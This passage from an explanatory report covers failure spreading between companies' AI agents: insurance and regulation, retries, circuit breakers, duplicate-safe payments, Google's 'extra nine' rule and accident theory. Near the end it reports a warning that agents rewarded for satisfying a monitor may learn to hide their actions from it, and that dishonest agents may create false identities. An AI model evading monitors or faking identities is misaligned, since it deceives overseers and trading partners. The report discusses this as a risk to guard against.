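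A firm would have a stronger incentive to invest in protection if it had to pay for the failures it passed on. It would then invest whenever protection cost less than (p + q)L, or 300 in the example. But proving where a failure began is difficult. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had contained it and where the bag had come from. Companies whose agents exchange messages may have the same trouble tracing a failure if each keeps only its own logs.

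Insurance works best if one insurer covers both firms. An insurer that covered only one would lower that firm's premium by 80 if it protected itself, because its partner could still pass on a failure. That discount is less than the 90 that protection costs. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a single insurer could require both firms to protect themselves and lower each premium by pL, or 100. Insurers would still have to check that customers keep their promises. They would also face claims from thousands of customers on the same day if a popular AI provider failed.

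An industry association can set a standard and let members refuse to deal with anyone who ignores it. Kunreuther and Heal propose that airlines refuse transferred bags from airlines that do not screen baggage. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly exclude agents that lack spending limits or have not passed a joint test. The threat of exclusion works when the excluded firm would lose significant business, so it is more likely to persuade a small supplier than a provider that most members rely on.

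A regulator can require protection or fine firms that go without it. In the example, a fine of just over 10 is enough, because it makes protection the cheaper choice even if the partner has none. Once both firms protect, nobody pays the fine. A subsidy of the same size would also work, but someone would have to keep paying it. The fine has to be much larger if a failure can reach many firms. For ten firms, in the last column of the table, it would be about 77.

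### European and British supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of the technology suppliers that many banks use. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the European financial authorities decide which suppliers are critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was developing AI models.

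The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or submit to an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay. They cannot directly order a supplier to follow a recommendation, but if it declines, national regulators can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of its service. This is hard to do when the banks cannot quickly replace the supplier.

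Britain's rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and apply to suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. The regulators can set standards for such a supplier, give it orders and limit the services it provides to financial firms. The supplier must report serious incidents and rehearse its response to them with some of its customers. The Treasury had not yet designated any supplier when AWS had its long outage in October 2025.

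Both systems deal with the part of the problem that banks cannot solve by contract, because each bank negotiates only for itself. A supervisor can ask how a cloud company's failure would affect all the banks together. But the rules are meant to protect the financial system, so a hospital that uses the same cloud company may benefit from the improvements but has no supervisor examining its own combination of suppliers.

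### One order and three companies' agents

Suppose a hotel chain's buying agent orders 400 lamps from a supplier's agent at $50 each, and a payment company's agent transfers the $20,000. Each company controls only its own software.

The first failure could be a misunderstanding. The hotel asks for 400 units, but the supplier's system counts in cartons of ten and prepares 4,000 lamps. A shared message format would not catch this if it only required a number in the quantity field. The companies also need a shared definition of "unit". NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software supplied figures in imperial units and NASA's software read them as metric.

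Next, the supplier's agent becomes slow. The hotel's software sends a 30-second deadline with its request for a quote, so the supplier knows when to stop working on it. If the supplier needs stock figures from a warehouse, it must give the warehouse less than 30 seconds, or the answer will arrive after the hotel has given up.

When the deadline passes, the hotel's software may try twice more, waiting longer each time. It adds a small random delay so that thousands of customers do not all retry in the same second. The retry limit has to cover the whole job, because otherwise the agent might restart the task and get three new attempts.

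After several failures in a row, a circuit breaker in the hotel's software stops all requests to the supplier for five minutes, then lets one through as a test. The hotel must also decide what its agent does in the meantime. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between failing open, like an exit door that unlocks in a power cut, and failing closed, like a bank vault that stays shut. When drafting a budget, the agent could fail open by using yesterday's price, but it should fail closed before spending $20,000.

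The supplier can also protect itself through load shedding, which means refusing some requests early so that it can complete the rest. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes two versions. Google Search looks through less of its index when overloaded, and a service under greater strain can return errors to the same group of users each time so that everyone else is unaffected.

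Refusing a consistent group of customers is especially important with agents, because one order takes many requests. Suppose an order needs five requests and the supplier must refuse 20% of its traffic. If it refuses requests at random and nobody retries, only 33% of orders (0.8⁵) are completed. If it refuses every request from the same 20% of customers, the other 80% complete their orders.

Isolation stops one customer's problems from spreading to the others. If the supplier gives each customer a separate share of its capacity, a faulty agent at the hotel can exhaust only the hotel's share. The disadvantage is that one customer's share may sit idle while another needs more capacity.

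A more expensive failure occurs when the payment company transfers the money but its reply is lost. The hotel's software tries again when the deadline passes, and the hotel could pay twice. To prevent this, the hotel attaches a unique key to the payment, and the payment company returns the original result whenever it receives that key again. Ordinary software should create the key from the order number, because a language model that writes a new request for each attempt might also generate a new key, and the second payment would look like a separate purchase.

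A wrong price is harder to notice. Suppose the lamps really cost $500 and a mistake in the supplier's price file caused the $50 quote. With origin tracking, each figure has a label naming its source, so the supplier can find every quote based on the file and warn those customers. However, the supplier can't trace the price past the first company whose agent copies it without the label.

The hotel may also change how much the agent can spend. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which a buyer lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Checking again before payment would prevent this. A cancellation window, in which the payment company holds the money for a day, would give a person time to correct the mistake. The supplier would also have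 to hold the lamps for that day, because cancelling the payment would not bring back goods that had already shipped.

The three companies can run joint tests to check whether these controls work together. In a trial order, they could deliberately drop the payment company's reply and insert a wrong price, then check that the hotel pays only once and that a cancellation reaches everyone. They should also disclose what they depend on, because if the supplier's backup and the payment company's agent use the same model provider, one outage could stop both the order and the refund.

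### Which controls have evidence behind them

The first controls in this example have a long record in ordinary software, while several of the others are mainly proposals when the agents belong to different companies:

| Control | Who must act | Use in ordinary systems | Use between companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, retry limits, circuit breakers | The company sending requests | Routine | Available now; effect on agents little measured |
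| Load shedding, isolation | The company receiving them | Routine in large services | Available now |
| Duplicate-safe requests | Both | Routine in payments | Available now, with ordinary software creating the key |
| Cancellation windows | Everyone in the transaction | Common in finance and retail | Mostly proposed |
| Shared message definitions | Everyone | Long established in banking | Early standards; meanings can still differ |
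| Origin tracking | Everyone who handles the data | Established in software security | Proposed |
| Joint tests | Everyone | Established in finance | Early research |
| Disclosed dependencies | Suppliers | Required of EU financial firms | No general system |

Load shedding has some of the best evidence behind it, because in the study by Huang and colleagues, engineers ended over half of the metastable failures by directly reducing load. But refusing requests does not stop other companies' agents from sending them.

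Cancellation has worked between companies in an emergency, as when exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the flash crash. They had a common rulebook and could reverse a trade in their records. Companies cannot undo an agent's email or shipment by changing a record.

Xing and Lin describe dependency maps, shared monitoring and checkpoints between layers as open research problems for AI agents. At a checkpoint, a planning agent would accept a model's output only if it passed certain tests, such as a limit on the model's uncertainty. Otherwise, the agent would ask a person or use a fallback. Xing and Lin also warn that repeated checks and spare systems use a lot of computing power, and suggest adjusting both to the risk. The hotel, for example, could run one check on an order of ten lamps and three on an order of 4,000.

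### Google's extra nine

Treynor and colleagues, who were engineers at Google, give a rule of thumb for how reliable the supplier has to be. A critical dependency, meaning anything whose failure makes the service fail too, should be about ten times as reliable as the service itself. They call this the "rule of the extra 9", because a service that aims for 99.99% availability needs critical dependencies with 99.999%.

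Their example shows where the rule comes from. A service with 99.99% availability can be down for 53 minutes a year. If it has five critical dependencies at 99.999%, their outages can use about 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. If the service has one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of its users, these count as 1.6 complete outages, so the engineers have 27/1.6, or about 17 minutes, to deal with each. Detecting the problem takes two minutes and getting an engineer to start work takes five, which leaves ten for the repair.

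Ten minutes is little time if the engineer first has to find the right person at another company. During its day-long outage, Microsoft took three hours to establish that its servers were missing rather than overrun by extra traffic, even though it owned all of them.

AI services can fall far short of the rule. A product that aims for 99.9% availability would need a model with 99.99%, which allows at most 53 minutes of downtime a year. Claude's published incidents in the summer of 2026 lasted about 11 hours in total over 50 days, although many requests still succeeded during them. Treynor and colleagues recommend making an unreliable dependency less critical, for example by offering a reduced service without it. The hotel's staff could place urgent orders by phone when the agent is unavailable.

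To apply the rule, a company also has to know its dependencies. A service that several suppliers rely on counts only once, however far down the chain it is. Even Google has had to search for hidden dependencies. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes public Google services that relied indirectly on internal systems with no reliability targets. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations will probably give only a rough order of magnitude, because some suppliers' reliability is unknown.

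The rule is much less useful for wrong answers. Engineers can measure how long an outage lasts, but a wrong price may go unnoticed for weeks. Some fallbacks also replace an outage with a possibly wrong answer, as when an agent uses yesterday's price because today's is unavailable.

Suppose the hotel nevertheless applies the rule and accepts one wrong order in 1,000. Each agent it depends on could then be wrong only once in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the hotel would need about 30,000 test orders without an error, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. The provider might well replace the model before the test was finished. Checking each large order against the supplier's signed price list would be cheaper and would not require an almost perfect model.

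### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Each of these controls is also software that can fail or affect the rest of the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards cannot eliminate accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. In such a system a serious accident will happen eventually, even if everyone does their job well. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

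Perrow argued that safeguards can make a system more complex. The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow also saw a contradiction in how such systems have to be run. They need central control and rehearsed responses, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but their complexity also requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement. Companies whose agents trade with one another may have neither, since no one is in charge and the agents act faster than the staff can follow.

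Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power plant and on US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, authority followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever knew most when the work became intense. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and watched one another's work. The group concluded that good organisation and backup could make complex, fast-moving systems very reliable.

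Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses. In 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was monitoring the early-warning radar there in case communications with the base failed. If it had hit the radar station, commanders in the United States might have mistaken the sudden silence for a Soviet attack.

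Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow did not say how often normal accidents should happen, so a long period without one does not refute his theory. Airlines have cut their fatal accident rate more than tenfold since about 1970 while adding a great deal of automation. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not show that the same habits would prevent accidents elsewhere. An aircraft carrier's crew also has one commander, common training and a government that pays for spare people, and the companies in the lamp order share none of these.

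For AI agents, the answer probably depends on how a safeguard changes the links between systems. A cancellation window adds time, and isolation removes a path that failures could spread along, so both reduce coupling. Failover creates a new path, as when Microsoft's automatic system moved Teams traffic onto a gateway that was about to run short of capacity. A shared monitoring system or identity register adds a dependency that every participant shares.

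Some safeguards can also change how the agents behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that if developers reward agents for satisfying a monitor, the agents may learn to hide what they are doing from it, and recommends keeping the monitor's scores out of training. A reputation system likewise gives a dishonest agent a reason to create false identities.

Companies can look for such effects by making the safeguard fail during a joint test. If the hotel's circuit breaker stops requests by mistake, the hotel loses five minutes. If a shared identity register goes down, every participating company's agents may stop at once. The companies therefore need to decide beforehand whether their agents can continue with the identities they last verified.
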